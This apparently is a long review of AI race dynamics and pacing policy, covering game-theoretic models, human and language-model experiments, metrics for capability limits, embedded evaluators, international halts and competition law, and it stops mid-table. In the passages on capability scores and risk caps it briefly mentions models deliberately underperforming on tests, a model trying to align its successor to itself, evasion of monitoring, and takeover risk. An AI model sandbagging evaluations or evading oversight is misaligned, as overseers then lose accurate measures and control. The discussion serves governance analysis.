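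A company can strengthen a rival's trust by revealing its internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator. Two San Francisco companies may learn of each other's progress fairly quickly anyway, because employees move between them. American and Chinese developers probably can't rely on employee movement for this information.

### Can too much openness increase the danger?

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model, by contrast, teams take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution* why both results can be right. In a single race, a team has no later chance to punish a rival for cutting corners. When a race continues over time, developers can use the same information to restrain themselves only if a rival does too.

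The older model also assumes that the teams know exactly what it takes to win and that being slightly ahead guarantees victory. Stafford and Trager doubt that these assumptions fit AI as long as nobody knows which discoveries are still needed. They might better fit the last weeks of a race, when the remaining steps are clear and nobody has time to respond to a cheater. If so, openness could help for years and then become dangerous near the end.

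If an inspector reported only whether each rival was keeping to the agreed pace, each might be able to respond to cheating without learning how narrow the other's lead was.

Even perfect openness would not make self-interested restraint safe. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger comes from developing AI rather than from using it, and that a firm that stops can't restart. If each firm can immediately see when the other has stopped, every equilibrium ends the race at or before a certain level of capability, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will follow. But the firms may take a large risk to get that far. In one illustrative contest, where a better product wins a larger market share, two firms can run a 78% chance of catastrophe before they stop together. If they split the market evenly regardless of quality, the chance is 22%.

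When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until catastrophe can become an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other will never stop for any reason. If trust is low, both race until catastrophe. If it is moderate, they might stop immediately or race forever. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about a rival's actions can also do harm, because each firm would like to stop second and keep the more advanced technology. A firm that will soon learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for confirmation, so both may wait. At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a much larger improvement restores it.

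### Sharing knowledge with a rival that stays out

A leader might also persuade a rival to leave the race. Stafford and Trager model two states that make discoveries at random while trying to reach one decisive breakthrough, which they call transformative AI. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under their proposed deal, the state that is behind does no research towards the breakthrough. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives its rival one of its older discoveries. If either state breaks the deal, they race.

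Both states can gain from this. The leader is certain to develop the technology first. The laggard receives a steady supply of tested technology without paying for the research, and avoids repeating the leader's accidents. Fewer accidents happen overall because only one state is experimenting.

Paying a rival to stay out of the race often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader only paid, its lead would grow with every discovery. Eventually the rival would be too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could stop paying. The rival would foresee this and might refuse the money from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the rival can always return to the race if the leader breaks its word. The commitment problem reappears only with the breakthrough itself, which the leader doesn't share.

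The size of the gap decides whether the deal works, and the right size depends on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

- **If they are worth little,** a large enough gap prevents a race. The laggard accepts the deal because it has little chance of winning, and if it is very far behind it may give up without one.
- **If they are worth a moderate amount and the breakthrough matters a great deal,** the gap may have to be neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader has too little to fear from a race and stops sharing.
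- **If they are worth too much,** no gap works, because at least one side always prefers to race.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the two states do not cooperate at any gap. The laggard would be willing to stay out, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to make the concessions that would keep it out.

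The deal can sometimes survive even if one side does not monitor the other. A laggard that does secret research might cause an accident that exposes it, and would spend resources on work whose results the leader was going to share anyway. For some parameter values in the model, these drawbacks are enough to deter it. If the laggard cannot observe the leader's discoveries, the two can instead agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. This arrangement is more fragile, because an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share on a scheduled date and appear to be cheating.

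Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the superpowers added the promises about civilian technology. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

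It is hard to tell how much of this the bargain achieved. Some countries gave up the bomb because an ally protected them. There is also evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, though joining the treaty seems to make them less likely to start a weapons programme.

A more basic difficulty for an AI version is that the deal would require a boundary between the discoveries a leader shares and the technology its rival gives up. In the model, both lie on the same path, so each transfer brings the laggard a step closer to the breakthrough. General-purpose AI models have this problem too, because a method that improves a medical assistant may also improve an automated AI researcher. The deal also restrains only the laggard. The leader might use its security to be more careful, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

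### People playing the race

Formal models assume that firms work out the best response to one another. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a technology company against one anonymous opponent.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earned 2.4 points and Safe earned 1; against an Unsafe opponent, they earned 2 and 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or both got 50 if they were level.

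Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows the average points a player can expect from choosing the same action in every round, followed by how often people in each group chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

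| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Share of actual choices that were Unsafe | 64% | 56% | 56% |

The first four rows produce two thresholds. When the maximum risk is above 0.515, a player facing an opponent who is always Safe does better by also being Safe. When the maximum risk is below 0.921, a player facing an opponent who is always Unsafe does better by also being Unsafe. Between the thresholds, each player does best by matching the other, much as in the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Both higher-risk groups were in this range.

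These thresholds apply only if players choose one action and never change it. A player who can adapt can do better against an opponent who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe once and then Safe for the rest of the race, which wins by half a step with very little risk. Always playing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels once players can use such strategies. At the 90% risk level, the only equilibrium among the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han examined is to start Safe and then copy the opponent's last move.

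Before collecting data, the researchers registered their main prediction, that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no detectable difference. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. Players did choose Unsafe more often at 10%, but the researchers added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group at 60%, so the difference may not be entirely due to risk.

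The opponent's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe. This fits the idea that people's restraint depends on their rival's, but it could also mean that some pairs were more aggressive throughout. In the researchers' preregistered model, which allows for such differences between pairs, the association is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

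The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of a player's lead was associated with roughly 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048). This result is not statistically significant if the analysis excludes the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The researchers also found this pattern while exploring the data, after their original hypotheses had failed. The idea is worth testing again, but it is not yet a reason to expect the second-placed AI company to be the reckless one.

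### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and compared 60 records of play from each with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%.

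Players with similar averages behaved differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all of them. GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three patterns, all mostly Safe. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it helped very little in predicting GPT-5-nano's moves.

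When Pham and colleagues replaced the most cautious of six short descriptions of the imaginary company's executive with the most risk-seeking one, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company or government used such models to rehearse a real race, the results would mostly reflect its own wording.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that asked it to update the state of the race after a move. They also had two OpenAI models play in groups of three, four and five. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of players, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't fairly test the theory that races with more competitors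 are more dangerous.

### What can a game for £1 show about companies?

In the human experiment, 100 points were worth £2. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about £1.18 each, while two who always chose Unsafe at the highest risk could expect 14p. With sums this small, people may play for fun and care more about winning than about the money. The 56% is therefore almost no evidence of how often a company would neglect safety when its survival was at stake.

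Small stakes matter less when studying how one choice leads to another. If strangers who can't talk and will never meet still tend to match each other's moves, matching doesn't depend on old grudges between chief executives or pressure from investors. Companies might match each other more strongly, because they have more to lose and can recognise a rival they will face again. They might also match less strongly, because their leaders can talk to one another and a board has more than two minutes to decide whether an aggressive move was a mistake.

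A larger difference is that an opponent's setback could not harm a player in this game. The loser kept its earlier points and faced no danger, so falling behind was the safest position. The risk was like that of a ruinous lawsuit over a company's own product, which falls on the company that took it. In a race towards a shared catastrophe, the careless company's failure would also hurt the careful one. Fear of this sustains pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but the experiment did not test that fear.

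The experiment also didn't test secrecy, since players always saw each other's last move. Researchers could easily add shared danger and secrecy by making a setback wipe out both players' earnings and by showing each move several rounds late. If the theory is right, players should hold back more when the danger is shared and high, and cheat more often when moves are shown late.

Tabletop exercises about AI races, such as Intelligence Rising, are a looser way to study the same problem. They are better at revealing moves that theorists had not thought of than at measuring how often restraint lasts, because two sessions rarely have the same conditions.

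## How could a limit on speed be measured, checked and enforced?

Rival developers can hold one another to a slower pace only if they agree on what counts as speed, and so far they don't. Many people in Washington and San Francisco now favour pacing AI, but Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Leicht expects governments to try it anyway, and fears that they will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody develops a better one in time.

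### Counting chips

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because chips are expensive physical objects. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many laws on frontier AI therefore assume that bigger pretraining runs are the path to stronger models. By 2025, companies were already getting large gains in other ways, such as letting models reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training methods differ in how much capability they yield for the same computing power. A cap on training-run size also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubles every year, a run at the cap after two years will achieve what would have taken four times the computing power when the cap was set.

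*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power. Each would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of all their work in the 25%. A company that used this share for capability work would be funding research that its competitors could also use. But companies might then keep their best secret algorithms out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes starting at about 5% and letting auditors approve exceptions.

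A fixed limit on the share of computing power used for capability research becomes less strict as companies buy more chips. If a company cuts that share from 50% to 5%, and its total computing power doubles every six months, then after 20 months the research will have as much computing power as it had before the cut. The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant share adds most of the extra time early in the transition, when extra time is least valuable.

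### Scores and dates

A limit could apply to capability itself, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. But a point on the index doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same improvement as going from 85 to 100. A rule that allowed ten points a year might therefore allow a more dangerous jump in some years than in others. Companies could also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company had trained it. Even an accurate score is available only after the company has built the model.

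A limit could also be based on dates, which are harder to dispute. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect when progress is slow. If models become twice as useful for research every two years, a nine-month-old model is 77% as useful as the newest one. If they become twice as useful every month, it is about 1/500 as useful. People who doubt that a rapid transition is coming can therefore accept the rule without expecting to lose much. The rule would also give the public access to new models before companies could use them to speed up their own research.

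Deciding what counts as AI research is the difficult part. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice, but companies would have a strong incentive to dispute each case.

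### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 uses pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a particular milestone. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which would be a natural place for a limit.

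Loss has an advantage over a count of chips because it falls when a company finds better pretraining algorithms as well as when it uses more computing power. A commenter quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase prefers it for this reason. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins and use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and explaining that loss would make a poor limit by itself because it doesn't measure anything models learn from reinforcement learning. The table shows four OpenAI models from Kaplan's comparison, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

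| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, since a company can change its loss by changing how it organises training or formats the test. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would escape such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of such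 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for closed models, a cap on perplexity would cut the speed of progress by about half at most, and possibly by less, because companies would work harder on whatever the cap left out.

A more basic problem is that each company measures loss on its own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. An outside evaluator could probably solve this by scoring every company's models on the same secret text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essays on the subject name no outside verifier.

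Neither company wants loss to be the only limit, and Kaplan is right that it can't be. Kaplan proposes setting limits on several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A company would have to stop when it reached any one of these limits, so it would gain less by gaming a single measure.

### Capping the risk itself

Speed matters mainly because of the danger it brings, so a government could try to limit the danger directly. Companies would have to make a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations would lead to an irreversible AI takeover during some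 future period. The government would average their estimates and forbid any company from exceeding a cap on this risk.

The proposal gives an example, which Gan later used, of an 18-month transition with a 75% chance of takeover at full speed. In this example, the regime lowers that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, each could then run an average risk of roughly 1% a month.

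These figures are illustrative judgements. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk comes to 0.95% per company per month, compared with 2.6% at full speed. If the regime stretched the transition to 30 months, the cap would have to be below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. A monthly cap therefore needs to tighten when development slows, or the extra months will offset the benefit. The AI Futures Project itself calls 1% a month enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate.

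Unlike cruder limits, a risk cap would give companies an incentive to reduce risk. A company could earn permission to continue by choosing a safer but less efficient algorithm. If it caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a chip limit would only slow the company down.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let companies proceed, so companies might continue dangerously with the assessors' approval. Westover also objects to waiting to slow down until a particular model looks too dangerous to deploy, comparing this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.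 That objection applies more to rules that only block deployments than to the AI Futures Project's version, which covers everything a company does.

The objection about judgement seems decisive for now. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models, and its industry-wide risk report gave no numerical estimates. Assessors who can't yet put a number on the risk can't tell a company with a 1% monthly risk from one with a 2% risk. Limits on computing power and the age of models are cruder, but an auditor can check them using existing records. They are also harder for a government to abuse, because they don't depend on an assessor's opinion of a particular company.

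### What an evaluator inside the company can see

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and wrote in November that the company had begun working with them. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them similar access to internal processes, systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its computing power.

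Evaluators with this access could check a limit on computing power or the age of models fairly well, but they would need to look for disguised violations. For example, a company could sell computing power to a friendly outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. This would formally count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on records of their customers' use. Auditors would check the logs and interview staff, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

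An evaluator can't inspect chips that a company hasn't declared, or find out from Anthropic's offices whether OpenAI is keeping to the same limit. The evidence an evaluator does see can also be ambiguous, as METR found at Anthropic in October.

Evaluators also can't tell the public everything they see. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment, saying the details might help its competitors move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the redacted evidence. This frustrates anyone who wants to judge the evidence, but it might work well enough for a speed limit, because rivals mainly need to know whether the company is complying.

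Amodei's model is bank supervision. American regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they can demand confidential records. But the problems examiners find may still go unfixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. AI evaluators have less power than bank supervisors, and in a rapid transition they would also have less time.

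### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear companies are a better example of rivals policing each other. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded a private inspectorate called the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Roughly every two years, the institute sends a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators to each plant for about two weeks. The team watches people work, interviews them, compares what it finds with the best practice in the industry and rates the plant from 1 to 5. The institute keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but at an annual meeting chief executives hear how their plants compare.

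Chief executives have financial reasons to comply, as well as a wish to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership and takes the ratings into account. Each company also has a financial interest in the others' safety, because under federal law every reactor owner in the country may have to pay more than $100 million per reactor if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

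The institute's peer pressure is backed by a government regulator that can close a plant, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania that pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute and other companies' executives then put pressure on the owner, and its top two executives left the following year.

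AI companies would find this harder to copy. In the 1980s, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by showing a plant to a neighbour's engineers. OpenAI could hardly let Anthropic's engineers study its unreleased models for two weeks. Nuclear operators also weren't trying to restrain a race. Each wanted the others to be careful and gained no market share by being careless itself. An AI company that secretly broke a speed limit, however, might take the lead.

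Another possible model is FINRA, a body that American brokers fund to police their own industry under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the AI industry and the administration could soon converge on something similar. The staff of such a body would work for neither rival, and it could have legal powers that the nuclear institute lacks.

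### Reputation, contracts and insurance

The easiest way to enforce a limit is through reputation. Amodei asks recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. This puts pressure on those companies, but only over things outsiders can see, so a company that secretly trained its next model two months early would lose no recruits.

Companies could sign a contract and each deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. To deter cheating, the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If a secret head start is worth $10 billion and evaluators catch half of all violations, the deposit must be more than $20 billion. Large AI companies might be able to afford that, but no deposit would be large enough if the head start could give a company a decisive strategic advantage. A contract between competitors to slow down might also break competition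 law.

Insurers could charge more for reckless development, as they do for badly run reactors. They would need about the same access as embedded evaluators, and would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Higher premiums could make companies more careful about accidents like the hacking incidents of 2026. But an insurer can't pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it, so it has little reason to price in the worst outcomes.

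### Speed limits in law

Only a law can bind a company that doesn't want to take part. Amodei proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei adds that obeying federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

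The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), is less specific about speed. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but the draft doesn't set those limits. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole transition in the AI Futures Project's example.

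*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the percentage of their computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research and development. It would also bar a company from using a model to automate frontier research for a set period after the company last changed the model's weights. During that period, the company could still train and evaluate the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The bill covers companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development.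 Because the bill's limits are based on computing power and dates, California could enforce them without first deciding how to measure risk.

Federal drafts rely more on measurements that nobody has yet developed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposed framework, notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating recursive self-improvement or loss of control. The framework leaves a government testing centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies the centre will measure. If the framework also overrode state laws immediately, there could be a period with no working rules.

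Enforcement would need penalties and a quick way to stop a company. Under a framework from ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the government would set binding standards, examine developers itself and fine those that don't comply. It could also issue emergency orders, which a court would promptly review. Developers would choose among accredited verifiers but would also have to accept audits that the government assigned, which partly addresses the worry that companies will pick lenient verifiers. Enacting such rules would depend on Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks a bill could pass but that the White House might not welcome it.

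### An international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping AI capability progress, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and required approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models for safe purposes.

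Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each H100 does about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster could therefore do some forbidden work, but training anything near the frontier would take a long time.

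The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because those would make runs below the limit more dangerous. This is much harder to verify than a limit on training runs, which need thousands of chips, because a few researchers can work on an algorithm with a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues concede that progress in AI could weaken their plan, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist. A halt is still easier to police than a speed limit in one respect, because inspectors only have to establish that large training runs aren't happening, and don't have to measure how fast they are going.

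### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading American companies would not bind anyone else. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

That gap limits how long a slowdown can delay the frontier. Suppose outsiders are three months behind and keep going at the same speed. If the leaders stop, outsiders catch up in three months. If the leaders drop to half speed, outsiders catch up in six months, during which the leaders make three months of progress instead of six. Either way, the leaders have delayed the frontier by three months, the size of their lead.

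The real bound is probably looser, because outsiders build on the leaders' work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in America. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The longer estimate makes sense if Chinese progress would fall to about half its present speed without American models to copy. Scher and colleagues expect catching up to take only about six months.

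A one-year delay lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47% in Gan's model. Three months would achieve far less, and Lifland thinks a slowdown might need to last many years. Even if China caught up, it wouldn't necessarily win, because American companies could speed up again if it was about to overtake them. China might also slow down if it saw that the United States was serious.

Export controls could lengthen the delay by slowing outsiders. If chip controls halved outsiders' speed again, the same lead would last twice as long. Amodei wants to keep these controls while seeking coordination with China, and Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills in Congress that Amodei supports. Controls take time to work because they don't remove chips that Chinese companies already own, and no law can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Better security at American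 companies may matter as much. A lead helps little if China can steal the newest model, and the AI Futures Project suggests that slowing capabilities while rapidly improving security could enlarge the lead.

A treaty that included China could provide years instead of months, but other countries would have to join too. Scher and colleagues expect that if an agreement covered only the United States and China, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. The treaty's members would also need to find hidden chips, which could threaten a slow frontier much more than a fast one.

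The collapse of a treaty could be especially dangerous after a long slowdown. Countries would have accumulated huge numbers of chips that they weren't using for capability research, and could switch them over as soon as the treaty failed. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, proposes that the parties deal with this through mutually assured destruction of computing power. A country that abandoned the treaty to race ahead would lose the chips it needed.

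## Would an agreement to slow down break competition law?

Companies that agree to produce less, or to release products later, usually do it to raise prices. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, exists largely to stop such agreements. An agreement among AI developers to slow down would look much the same, even if its only purpose was to prevent a catastrophe.

American judges may soon have to consider the question. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They say the companies illegally agreed, mainly on 12 September, to slow down, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. Amodei published his call for pacing on the morning of 12 September, and the leaders of the other three companies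 endorsed it within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. A signed pact with dates and penalties would be much stronger.

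### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so judges apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists direct restraints on prices, output and competitive bidding in this category, along with deals to divide up a market.

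A joint pause might count as a restraint on output. If it did, the developers would lose without a chance to argue that their models were dangerous (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Congress had decided in passing the act that competition was good for the public, so companies could not defend themselves by arguing that it was harmful in their industry.

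Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward an AI pause, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against an agreement even if it would probably survive in court.

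### Article 101 of the EU treaty

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production and technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching a formal agreement. The article applies to agreements that affect the European market, even if American companies make them in California. The European Commission can fine a company that violates it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

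Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty has a written exemption. Under Article 101(3), an agreement is lawful if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions. A joint pause would satisfy some of these more easily than others.

- **It brings progress.** The agreement has to improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Developers could argue that a model they can control is a better product.
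- **Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.** This should be easy if the danger is real, because the people who use AI would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else.
- **Every restriction is necessary.** A pause that lasted longer than the safety work required would fail.
- **Enough competition remains.** Developers could still compete on price and service, but if they all paused, nobody would be competing to build the next generation of models.

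The burden of proof is a serious obstacle, since even METR could not put a number on the risk from the developers' current models.

In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. Buyers lost some of the cheapest machines, but they would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and everyone would benefit from less pollution. A pact to stop training one dangerous kind of model would resemble that agreement. A pact to improve all models more slowly would be harder to defend, because the washing machine makers remained free to develop better machines as fast as they liked.

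Hua and Belfield (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*, examined under the EU's Article 101 several proposals for cooperation among AI developers. One was the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) warns that keeping this promise could also break American law. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist another company without an agreement.

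### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest?

The table gives a rough ranking that applies to both American and European law. An agreement's details could move it up or down.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
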